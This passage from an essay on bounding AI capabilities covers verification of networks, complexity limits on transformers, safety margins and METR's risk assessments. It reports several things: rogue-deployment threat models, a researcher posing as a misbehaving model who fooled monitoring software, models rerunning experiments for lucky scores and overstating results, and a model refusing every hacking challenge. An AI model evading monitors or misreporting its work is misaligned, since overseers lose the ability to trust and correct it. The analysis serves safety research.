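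Barrett and colleagues recommend removing the first part. They list 11 objections under inability and rate three as high severity, seven as moderate and one as structural. The three high-severity objections are that the model might recognise the tests, that both findings rest on the same kind of test, and that tools or memory might add to its stealth. They say many of their objections would defeat an argument that relied on inability alone, and they find it somewhat incoherent to keep a part they describe elsewhere as flawed.

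An inability argument can reasonably serve as one part among several. If harm requires the model both to be able to scheme and to get harmful code past the checks, the risk is at most the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose the chance of getting past the checks is 1 in 1,000, and weak inability evidence leaves a 50% chance that the model can scheme. The limit is 1 in 1,000 with or without the inability evidence, so including it does no damage. Multiplying the two probabilities to claim 1 in 2,000 would be a mistake, because they are not independent: a model that can scheme is also more likely to get past the checks.

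A sound inability argument would also have an advantage over control arguments, because it would still hold when the model moved from its developer to a customer. Barrett and colleagues agree that an inability argument that assumed nothing about oversight would be very useful to companies that build products on these models. They doubt that such an argument will remain possible for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

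That doubt applies much less to weaker models, and developers still approve them on the grounds of inability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical capability levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. If an assessment places a model below all of the framework's thresholds, Google accepts the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to such harm. This is the prerequisite argument again, and it covers only the paths that Google foresaw.

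RobotCorp seems right to drop DeepMind's version, because the stealth threshold depended on oversight that RobotCorp didn't have. A better candidate would be a narrow skill that neither the user nor the surrounding software can supply, tested after training the model on correct examples. Situational awareness and the skills behind stealth are poor choices for an argument meant to last. The reviewers point out that awareness, planning and an understanding of other people's minds all make a model more useful, so its developer is working to improve them.

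## Upper bounds that are proved rather than tested

The argument that a model can't cause a harm because it lacks a necessary skill depends on people having thought of every route to that harm. Researchers who verify small neural networks avoid this problem because they work out from a network's weights what it can and cannot output. They can therefore bound the same quantity from below and above, as Archimedes did for pi using polygons.

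### Trapping a network's output

Suppose a network classifies photographs, and an attacker may change each pixel very slightly. Someone verifying the network wants to know how far the worst permitted change can shift its scores. Testing changes gives only a lower bound on that shift.

A tiny network shows how to get an upper bound as well. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take

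f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

and look for its largest output. Testing x = 0.5 gives 0.5 and testing x = 1 gives 1, so the largest output is at least 1.

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound by replacing each number with a range that must contain it.

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. So ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1.
3. So their sum lies between 0 and 2.

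The largest output is therefore at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the ranges don't reflect that ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can't both reach 1 at the same time. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, and ReLU(−x) only at x = −1.

Splitting the range at 0 fixes this. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1. The sum is therefore at most 1 in both halves, which matches the lower bound, so the largest output is exactly 1.

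Verifiers can sometimes get the same answer without splitting, by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1.

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) applied outer bounds to image classifiers. The method computes a convex region that contains every set of final scores the permitted changes to an image can produce. If the network's answer is the same throughout the region, no permitted change can alter it, even if the attacker knows everything about the network. Because the region is larger than necessary, the method also flags some images that no attacker could exploit.

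Enough splitting closes the gap in networks like these, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose input might be positive or negative. Fifty such ReLUs can produce 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the current state of the field. For each problem, a verifier has to prove a property of a network, or find an input that violates it, within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

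The 94% success rate applies to problems that people chose for a competition. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is a well-known image classifier, and in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel.

Transformers, which underlie nearly all current language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component with a simpler one. The permitted change is one step on a 256-level brightness scale. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked language models, which are small by current standards, have about 100,000 times as many parameters.

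The competition report also contains brackets like Archimedes'. One of its benchmarks comes from a test that gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. For each image, it either showed that the attacker can succeed by finding a harmful change, proved that the attacker can't, or ran out of time. The images on which it ran out of time make up the gap between the lower and upper bounds. The table gives the results for four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

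| Network | Permitted change (brightness levels) | Attacker succeeds on at least | Attacker succeeds on at most | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 27.4% | 34.0% | 6.6 |
| Wide | 2 | 25.4% | 39.7% | 14.3 |
| Standard | 8 | 63.2% | 64.5% | 1.3 |
| Wide | 8 | 64.1% | 65.4% | 1.3 |

These figures include images that the network gets wrong even without any change. The networks' designers had trained them to be easy to verify, but 1,433 images in the second row remained undecided for the wide network.

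A proof from a verifier is only as reliable as the verifier's software. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the verifier NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. Because computers round numbers, a proof about exact arithmetic may also fail on a real computer when an output lies very close to the boundary. One benchmark includes planted counterexamples that are hard to find, to test the verifiers much as password-locked models are used to test elicitation. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

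Even a much faster verifier would need a precise property to prove. "The label stays the same for every image within this distance" is precise because it is a statement about numbers. Nobody has a formula for "this text would help a novice make a virus", so a verifier would have to use a substitute, such as another program's judgement of the text.

### Proved bounds for one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses such a substitute to prove bounds for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each bound covers one fixed prompt rather than every input. It applies to the probability that the model's response has a certain property, as judged by a program that always gives the same verdict on the same text.

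A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER explores the possible responses as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished branch.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and something else with 0.1. BEAVER extends A and finds that the response stops there half the time. The judging program classifies that response as harmless, so the chance of a harmful response is at most 0.70. BEAVER then extends B and finds that the response stops there 90% of the time. The program classifies that response as harmful, so the chance of a harmful response is at least 0.27. Further steps can only narrow this range.

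In one experiment, the researchers combined requests likely to produce toxic text with system prompts designed to encourage it. The average lower and upper bounds on the chance of a toxic response were 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B, and 76% and 98% for Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt took about two minutes.

These bounds have no statistical error, but they are wide. The average gap was more than 20 percentage points for all five models, because many improbable responses together carry a lot of probability. Ordinary sampling can give a much lower ceiling if we accept 95% confidence. The budget of 2,500 model runs per prompt is enough for 78 complete responses of 32 tokens. If none of them were toxic, the zero-failure formula would give a ceiling of 3.8%.

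BEAVER's upper bound also applies only to a narrow protocol, with one prompt, the model's unmodified probabilities, and responses of up to 32 tokens (16 in a test of leaked email addresses). Wadhwa and colleagues say that the number of branches grows very rapidly as responses get longer. But an attacker can choose the prompt, and AISI's hacking runs used up to 100 million tokens.

The researchers extend the method by sampling 300 prompts per task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy test give each model more than a 10% chance of revealing an address. This is a lower bound on the risk, and it applies only to the collection of prompts they sampled from.

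### Liu's inner and outer sets

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proposes upper and lower bounds on what a language model can do across many tasks at once. It fixes a list of situations, a list of actions and a budget. A decision rule assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The achievable set contains every rule the model can carry out within the budget, and every random mixture of those rules.

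With two situations and two actions, we can draw this set inside a square. Let p be the chance that the model takes action A in the first situation, and q the chance that it takes A in the second. Every rule is then a point (p, q).

Testers build the inner set from behaviour they have elicited. Each way of running the model gives a point, and mixtures of these ways fill in the polygon between the points. Testers build the outer set from probes, which are tasks that reward particular actions. If the best possible result on a probe that rewards p + q is 1.2, no achievable rule lies beyond the line p + q = 1.2. Lines from many probes together enclose the achievable set.

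Now take a new task with the same situations and actions, and measure performance by average loss, where lower is better and each mistake costs at most L. The theorem gives

lowest loss in the outer set ≤ model's lowest loss ≤ lowest loss in the inner set

The left-hand side is an upper bound on performance. If every point of the outer set is within a distance δ of the inner set, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most L√a δ, where a is the number of actions. Testers would therefore have both bounds for a task they had never run, which no ordinary benchmark score provides.

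Liu also proves when system B can serve as a ceiling for system A. B does at least as well as A on every such task, at the same budget, if and only if B's achievable set contains A's (counting limits of achievable rules as achievable). OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 would cover every task only if o3's achievable set contained gpt-oss's. That containment fails if gpt-oss really does better than o3 on even one task, however far behind it is on the others.

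### What each probe has to achieve

For n situations and a actions, a sufficient number of probes is

(1 + 8R/δ)^(n(a − 1)), where R = √(n(1 − 1/a))

With 10 situations, 2 actions and an error δ of 0.1, R is √5, or about 2.236. The expression in brackets is then about 179.9 and the exponent is 10, so the formula gives about 3.5 × 10^22 probes. Running them at a million per second would take about a billion years. Even then, the guarantee for a new task would allow a gap of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

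Fewer probes might be enough. Liu also proves a minimum number of probes, but it applies only to errors up to 1/(8a), which is 0.0625 in this example, and it includes an unspecified constant. The minimum grows about 23-fold each time the error halves.

A deeper problem than the number of probes is that each probe must come with a policy (a way of running the model) whose loss is close to the lowest possible. If the ten situations are equally common, the loss must be within 0.0025 of that minimum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring the losses accurately enough would also take about 18 million fresh trials per probe.

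The theorem therefore assumes that testers have almost fully elicited the model on every probe, which they don't know how to establish. Suppose the best rule they find has p + q = 1.2, and they draw their line there. If somebody later builds a better scaffold and reaches p = q = 0.9, the line will have excluded an ability that the model had all along.

The gap between the two sets could be small despite this mistake. Testers would use the same elicited policies to place the inner points and the outer lines, so adding probes would bring the lines close to the points even if the policies were poor. Researchers who had only the original CyberSecEval 2 prompt could have closed the gap almost completely and still missed all the capability that Naptime brought out.

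In network verification, the outer region comes from the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched. Liu's outer set does depend on the search, because the theorem can turn near-best results on some tasks into a ceiling on others, but testers have to find those results themselves. They could do this for a short, fixed list of methods by trying them all, but the ceiling would then apply only to those methods.

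### When the situations have no end

Language models face open-ended work rather than a fixed list of ten situations. For this case, Liu considers an easier problem, where the model follows a single unknown rule for choosing between two actions. Testers want to predict the probability of each action, and their error is averaged over the situations that come up in use.

The smallest error bound that tests can guarantee is half the untested share of the workload. If tests of the most common situations cover 80% of the workload, the worst-case error is 0.1. If the most common situation makes up half the workload, the next a quarter, and so on, ten tests are plenty because they leave less than a thousandth of the workload untested.

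If no situation comes up twice, the guaranteed error is 1/2 after any finite number of tests. Testers could guarantee the same error without any tests by always predicting a 50% chance of each action. Real prompts are finite in number, but most long ones are so rare that any practical set of tests covers almost none of the total.

This result is pessimistic because it allows the model's behaviour in one situation to be unrelated to its behaviour in every other. Real models usually treat similar requests similarly, so tests give some evidence about untested cases. To prove an upper bound from this similarity, someone would have to prove how similar the behaviour must be. The average also doesn't show what an attacker can do, since they may seek out a rare situation that the tests missed.

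### Cases that look identical

Some upper bounds need no tests because they follow from the information the model receives. Mahran's theory relies on the fact that a system must treat two situations alike if it can't tell them apart, and Liu derives an upper bound on accuracy from this. When two equally common situations look the same but need opposite answers, the system is right at most half the time, however long it reasons.

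In Liu's example, a model has to determine whether two random bits differ. If it is given only one of them, it can't do better than chance. Giving it the other bit as well raises the highest possible accuracy from 50% to 100%.

The ceiling is much lower when there are more possibilities. Suppose a system chooses a 20-digit password at random, and nothing the model can see depends on it. A billion guesses then succeed with a probability of at most 10^9/10^20, or 1 in 100 billion. This bound holds for any method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

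The bound covers only break-ins that rely on guessing the password, not other routes such as an employee revealing it or the model finding a way around the login page. The bound also no longer applies once the model sees anything computed from the password, such as an encrypted copy. The two cases then look different, and the password is safe only if recovering it from the copy takes too much computation.

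### What one pass of a transformer can't compute

Limits on computation can also set upper bounds. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer text gives each layer more to process but adds no layers, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.

In complexity theory, the class TC⁰ describes this kind of shallow computation. It contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

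Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass stays within TC⁰ if the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. They attribute this limit to the transformer's parallel design, which also makes training at huge scale possible. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond what is practical.

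If the precision doesn't grow at all, the limit is stricter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) places such transformers in AC⁰, a class of circuits without majority gates. These circuits provably can't compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and on long random strings they do hardly better than guessing.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn results like these into ceilings on accuracy. In one task, a model must follow an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations and name the final orientation. They prove that on long enough lists, a transformer that can't use written reasoning beats guessing by at most a margin that quickly becomes negligible. Its accuracy falls to 1/60, or about 1.7%, however it was trained.

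Their experiments with small transformers agree with the theory. Four-layer models that wrote out their reasoning solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

But the theorem applies only to lists that are long enough. Models trained to answer without written reasoning could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. At any fixed length, a large enough circuit could store all the answers in a table, so the theorem doesn't give a ceiling for a particular model on lists of, say, 50 rotations. A certifier would still have to test the model to find where it starts to fail.

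### Why written reasoning lifts the limit

When a model writes out its reasoning, it reads each token back before producing the next, so a hundred tokens of reasoning give it a hundred sequential passes. In the rotation task, the model can write down the object's orientation after each step, so each pass only has to combine one orientation with one rotation.

The reasoning has to get longer as the problem does. He and colleagues also trained models to record the orientation only after every few rotations, and those models did no better than guessing. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) summarises how the limit changes with the amount of reasoning. The exact results depend on assumptions about precision and how the model weighs different parts of the text.

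| Length of the written reasoning | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input length | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the input length | At most what a computer can do in time proportional to the square of the input length |
| Any polynomial in the input length | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

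The last two rows describe what transformers can do with suitable weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) notes that it does not study whether training would find those weights. Real models can fall far short. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B, which has public weights, followed four rotations correctly 62% of the time and eight rotations only 29% of the time. Written reasoning therefore removes the proved upper bound, but a particular model may still lack the ability.

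Tools also lift the limit. A model that can run code can write a short program and have the computer apply the rotations one after another. The single-pass ceiling therefore holds only when the model has neither written reasoning nor tools. It could apply to a system that must answer at once, such as a fast filter for incoming messages, but anyone with the weights of a general model can let it write out its reasoning.

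The difference is large on ordinary benchmarks as well. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's reasoning with filler on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 82 percentage points. A test without reasoning would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

A model that reasons at length on a fixed budget can still perform only a limited number of operations, so a proof that a task needs more would establish an upper bound on what the model can do. But such proofs are rare. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

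### Which limits depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. A popular one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A stronger version of the hypothesis was refuted too.

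None of the limits on transformers described here relies on either version. The proofs that a single pass stays within TC⁰ or AC⁰ build circuits that simulate the transformer, so they need no assumption about which problems are hard. The parity result is also unconditional.

The ceiling of 1/60 on the rotation task depends on the unproved assumption that shallow circuits can't solve every problem in a somewhat larger class called NC¹. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't refute this assumption. But if somebody found shallow circuits that solve the rotation task, the ceiling would lose its support, just as ceilings based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis now have.

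## Adding a margin, setting an expiry date and deciding

Nobody can prove how much a determined attacker could get out of a large language model, but developers still have to decide whether to release it. They usually leave a safety margin between the best test result and the level they consider dangerous. METR (2024) justified such a margin on the grounds that the developer may keep improving the model before the next tests, and that reckless or malicious outsiders may improve it too, especially if they steal the weights.

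### A worked example

The calculation has three parts:

estimated ceiling = measured level + allowance for missed elicitation + allowance for later improvement

If the result is below the danger threshold, the developer can go ahead. Time horizons tend to grow by doubling, so allowances for them are easier to treat as multipliers.

Suppose a developer wants to keep training and using new models for six months before its next full round of tests. Its best model has a time horizon of 3 hours, with a 95% interval that reaches up to 6 hours. The developer starts from 6 to allow for chance. It assumes that better elicitation would at most double the horizon, and that models become dangerous at 40 hours. It also assumes that horizons will keep doubling every 196 days, the long-run trend that METR measured. Six months of growth then multiplies the horizon by 1.9:

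6 hours × 2 × 1.9 = about 23 hours

That is below 40 hours, so the developer can continue. The same assumptions give an expiry date:

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / today's ceiling)

METR has also discussed a faster recent trend, with a doubling every four months. The table shows how long the certificate lasts under each trend. The growth rates come from measurements, but the starting horizon, the threshold and the elicitation allowance are assumptions.

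| Allowance for missed elicitation | Ceiling today | Time left, doubling every 196 days | Time left, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 12 hours | 11 months | 7 months |
| × 3 | 18 hours | 7 months | 4.6 months |
| × 7 | 42 hours | none | none |

A factor of seven is plausible, because AISI found a difference of that size on hacking tasks when it raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. A developer who knew of that result but had tested only at the smaller budget could not certify even today's model.

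The final figure also has no stated confidence level. Multiplying a 95% limit by two guesses doesn't produce another 95% limit.

### Evidence for the size of the allowance

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these gains. The researchers reviewed five types of improvement that people can make after a model's initial training: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating better training data. Different improvements help with different tasks, so they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain. If adding a scaffold improves a model's performance as much as training it with ten times the compute would, the scaffold's gain is 10.

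Epoch AI, the research group that published the study, reports that some improvements helped as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. If developers increase training compute fourfold a year (an assumed rate), that equals 14 to 26 months of growth.

A certifier can't simply put 5 or 20 into the formula, because extra training compute doesn't raise a time horizon in proportion. Today's testers also use some tools and scaffolds already, so the allowance should cover only what they left out. But an attacker can combine several improvements, and the gain from one doesn't show how much the combination would add.

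A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official scaffold. OpenAI then turned on two settings already used in its products. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, shortened the record of a long session so the model could continue. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so GPT-5.6 Sol didn't necessarily win three times as many games.

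An allowance of three times the measured score would have just covered this gain, but not the next generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, though not necessarily on the same games. This does not make any ceiling on GPT-5.6 Sol wrong, since GPT-6 Astra is a different model. But a developer who wants one certificate to cover its future models too needs a much larger allowance.

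These examples vary too much to support a standard factor for the margin. Naptime raised scores twentyfold on CyberSecEval 2, while some of the tests with larger token budgets showed almost no gain. The best evidence for a particular margin is probably a recent experiment on similar tasks, in which a second team tries to beat the first team's score.

### METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, shows in detail how to calculate an allowance for later improvement. METR wanted to know whether, within six months, OpenAI's models might be able to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or carry out "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without human help and avoids being shut down.

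1. **Measure the current model.** The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes.
2. **Estimate the growth rate.** METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave one plausible horizon for the model and one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
3. **Extrapolate.** METR started each projection 60 days before the release, because OpenAI might already have been using a similar model internally.
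4. **Take a high estimate.** For each future date, METR used the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most other extrapolations from the same trend would stay below 20 hours, and used that as its upper bound.

It then argued that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either danger. A tenfold speed-up leaves people with at most a tenth of their original work. METR expected that, at least in some areas, just reviewing and correcting an AI's code would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so researchers would have to hand nearly everything over to the AI with little oversight. Models that fail half of all 20-hour tasks seem too unreliable for that. METR had also found that models do worse in real work than on its benchmarks, so it treated benchmark results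 as rough upper estimates of what they can do in practice.

The argument relied on information from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also gave METR confidential information supporting the 20-hour bound. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

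METR made an explicit exception for breaks in the trend, because a major algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could make the forecast too low. This is a big exception, since a certifier would most want warning of a sudden jump.

METR allowed less for missed elicitation. It checked other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse than its own, and found that tokens beyond 5 million per attempt helped only modestly. It also recalculated the horizon with successful cheating runs counted as successes and seven faulty tasks removed. The estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. But the worst case for April was about 2.3 times the upper end of the original interval, and applying the same growth to 17.4 hours would give 40 hours, twice METR's bound. Counting every cheating run as a success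 overstates the model's ability, but it is safer for an upper bound to be too high than too low.

The forecast date has now passed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, gives a horizon of about 6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. METR's May estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is above the forecast's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes, though the estimate's interval starts at 8.5 hours. METR had forecast only OpenAI's models and had since changed its set of tasks, so the Mythos Preview result doesn't refute the forecast, but its worst case would have been a poor upper bound for the industry as a whole.

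### From time horizons to means, motive and opportunity

In 2026 METR began to rely less on a single ceiling. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A harmful action requires the means to do it, a motive to try, and an opportunity to get past the company's safeguards.

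METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says they couldn't hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Four companies, February to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
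| Subject | One model and the next six months of development | Agents in use inside the companies |
| Main upper bound | A time horizon below 20 hours | Agents can't make a rogue deployment highly robust |
| Inside information | Written assurances | Access to the best internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public data |
| Expected to weaken | After six months, or if the trend breaks | In the coming months |
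| Company control over publication | OpenAI had to approve the report | Companies could withdraw early or redact their information, but had no right of approval |

The change was partly a response to more capable models. By 2026 agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert weeks, provided progress was easy to check, so a 20-hour upper bound no longer held for that kind of work. METR found the agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, and based the new bound partly on those weaknesses.

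METR also tested the safeguards. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they need written reasoning for difficult tasks and a monitor can read it. This part of the argument is about what a model could get away with inside a particular company, so it doesn't apply to a copy running elsewhere.

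METR says its deeper access let it bound the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. The access was better, but METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusion. Outsiders can't check how much difference these omissions made.

In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has since proposed a regular programme to examine a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its progress. Fewer visible incidents would not necessarily be good news. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

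### How a failed research test went out of date

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether models can do original AI research. Owen and Bye chose a recent training method called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

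On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

These are lower bounds on research ability, measured on one problem with one budget. Some of the failure may have come from bad strategy, since the models spent part of their effort chasing lucky scores. They might have done better with a scaffold that prevented this.

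OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 before Owen and Bye had finished their write-up. The new models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. The October figure of 15% was therefore out of date for the best models, and the test could no longer measure whether new models can invent such a method. To repeat the test, Epoch AI would need a paper published after the models' training data ends.

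One negative result has held up better. No model matched the original paper's score, even when it had memorised the paper or Owen and Bye had given it a copy. Carrying out a known method should be easier than inventing it, so this failure is stronger evidence that the models lack a research skill, by the same reasoning as an inability argument. However, the result covers only one method, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast.

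### Re-testing a closed model

An expiry date is useful only if the developer can act when it arrives. With a closed model, the developer can re-test using new scaffolds, as Clymer proposes, and add safeguards or withdraw access if the result is bad. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, so re-testing every few months is feasible, but it may not give a useful ceiling. In the title of their November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment and colleagues describe abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

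Nobody can recall released weights, so their original allowance has to last as long as people use the copies. Suppose that each year, better scaffolds and fine-tuning double what a fixed set of weights can do. A closed model that the developer re-tests every six months then needs an allowance of 1.4 times, while released weights that stay in use for five years need an allowance of 32 times. Gains from the same weights would probably slow well before five years, but a developer who releases them can't rely on that.

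Newer models reduce the extra risk from old weights, because an attacker will usually prefer a better model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. An open-weight model may therefore be obsolete within a year. We can then expect less harm from it, but its obsolescence doesn't set an upper bound on what it can do.

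### When a company can't rule a capability out

If the estimated ceiling is above the threshold, the developer hasn't ruled out that the model is dangerous. Developers have increasingly responded by applying the safeguards for a dangerous model, even though they haven't shown that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore made the weights harder to steal and added measures to stop people from using the model to develop such weapons. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection, so the decision still depended on an upper bound, though a higher one than for earlier models.

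OpenAI usually says it is "treating" a model as High capability. It said this about biology in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), where the test results were mixed. The model scored 77% on questions about tacit knowledge, close to the experts' 80%, but it scored below the experts at finding errors in published protocols.

Refusals made some scores hard to interpret, so OpenAI also reported what the scores would be if every refusal counted as a success. On a test of troubleshooting unpublished protocols, this raised the model's score to 40%, above the expert benchmark of 36.4%. The adjusted score is an upper limit on what the model would have scored on the test if it had never refused, provided its other answers stayed the same. But this limit is useless for the long written questions about biological threats, where it would be 100% because the model refused every question.

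OpenAI handled hacking differently in the same system card. It said the model did not reach the High level, but that it expected future models to do so soon. OpenAI describes excelling on all three of its hacking evaluations as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a poor result on any one of them is enough to keep a model below that level. This may not be safe, because one of the three covers only web applications, and a model could be bad at attacking those but good at attacking operating systems.

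By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its position on hacking. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the family, including the small, cheap one, as High in both biology and hacking. It said none of them reached High in AI self-improvement.

Once a model has crossed one threshold, the question is whether it has crossed the next. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, treats the model as reaching the company's lower biology threshold, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. METR's exception for breaks in trend concerns the same weakness. A margin based on past gains is too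 small if the next gain is much larger. For novel weapons, there may also be no correct examples to check the elicitation against.

Evaluators can also agree about the danger a model poses but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. An early-warning threshold is meant to be set well below the level of real danger, so crossing it unnoticed need not cause harm, but it leaves less time to respond than the warning was meant to provide.

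### Weighing false alarms against missed capabilities

A false alarm also does harm. Strong safeguards can block scientists and security staff with legitimate requests. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at a set of hacking challenges, which suggests how extensive the blocking can be. Delaying a model also costs the developer money and deprives users of its benefits.

A simple comparison shows how sure a developer needs to be before it acts. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, L the expected harm if it does and the developer takes no precautions, r the share of that harm that a precaution prevents, and C the precaution's cost. The precaution is worthwhile if

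p × r × L > C

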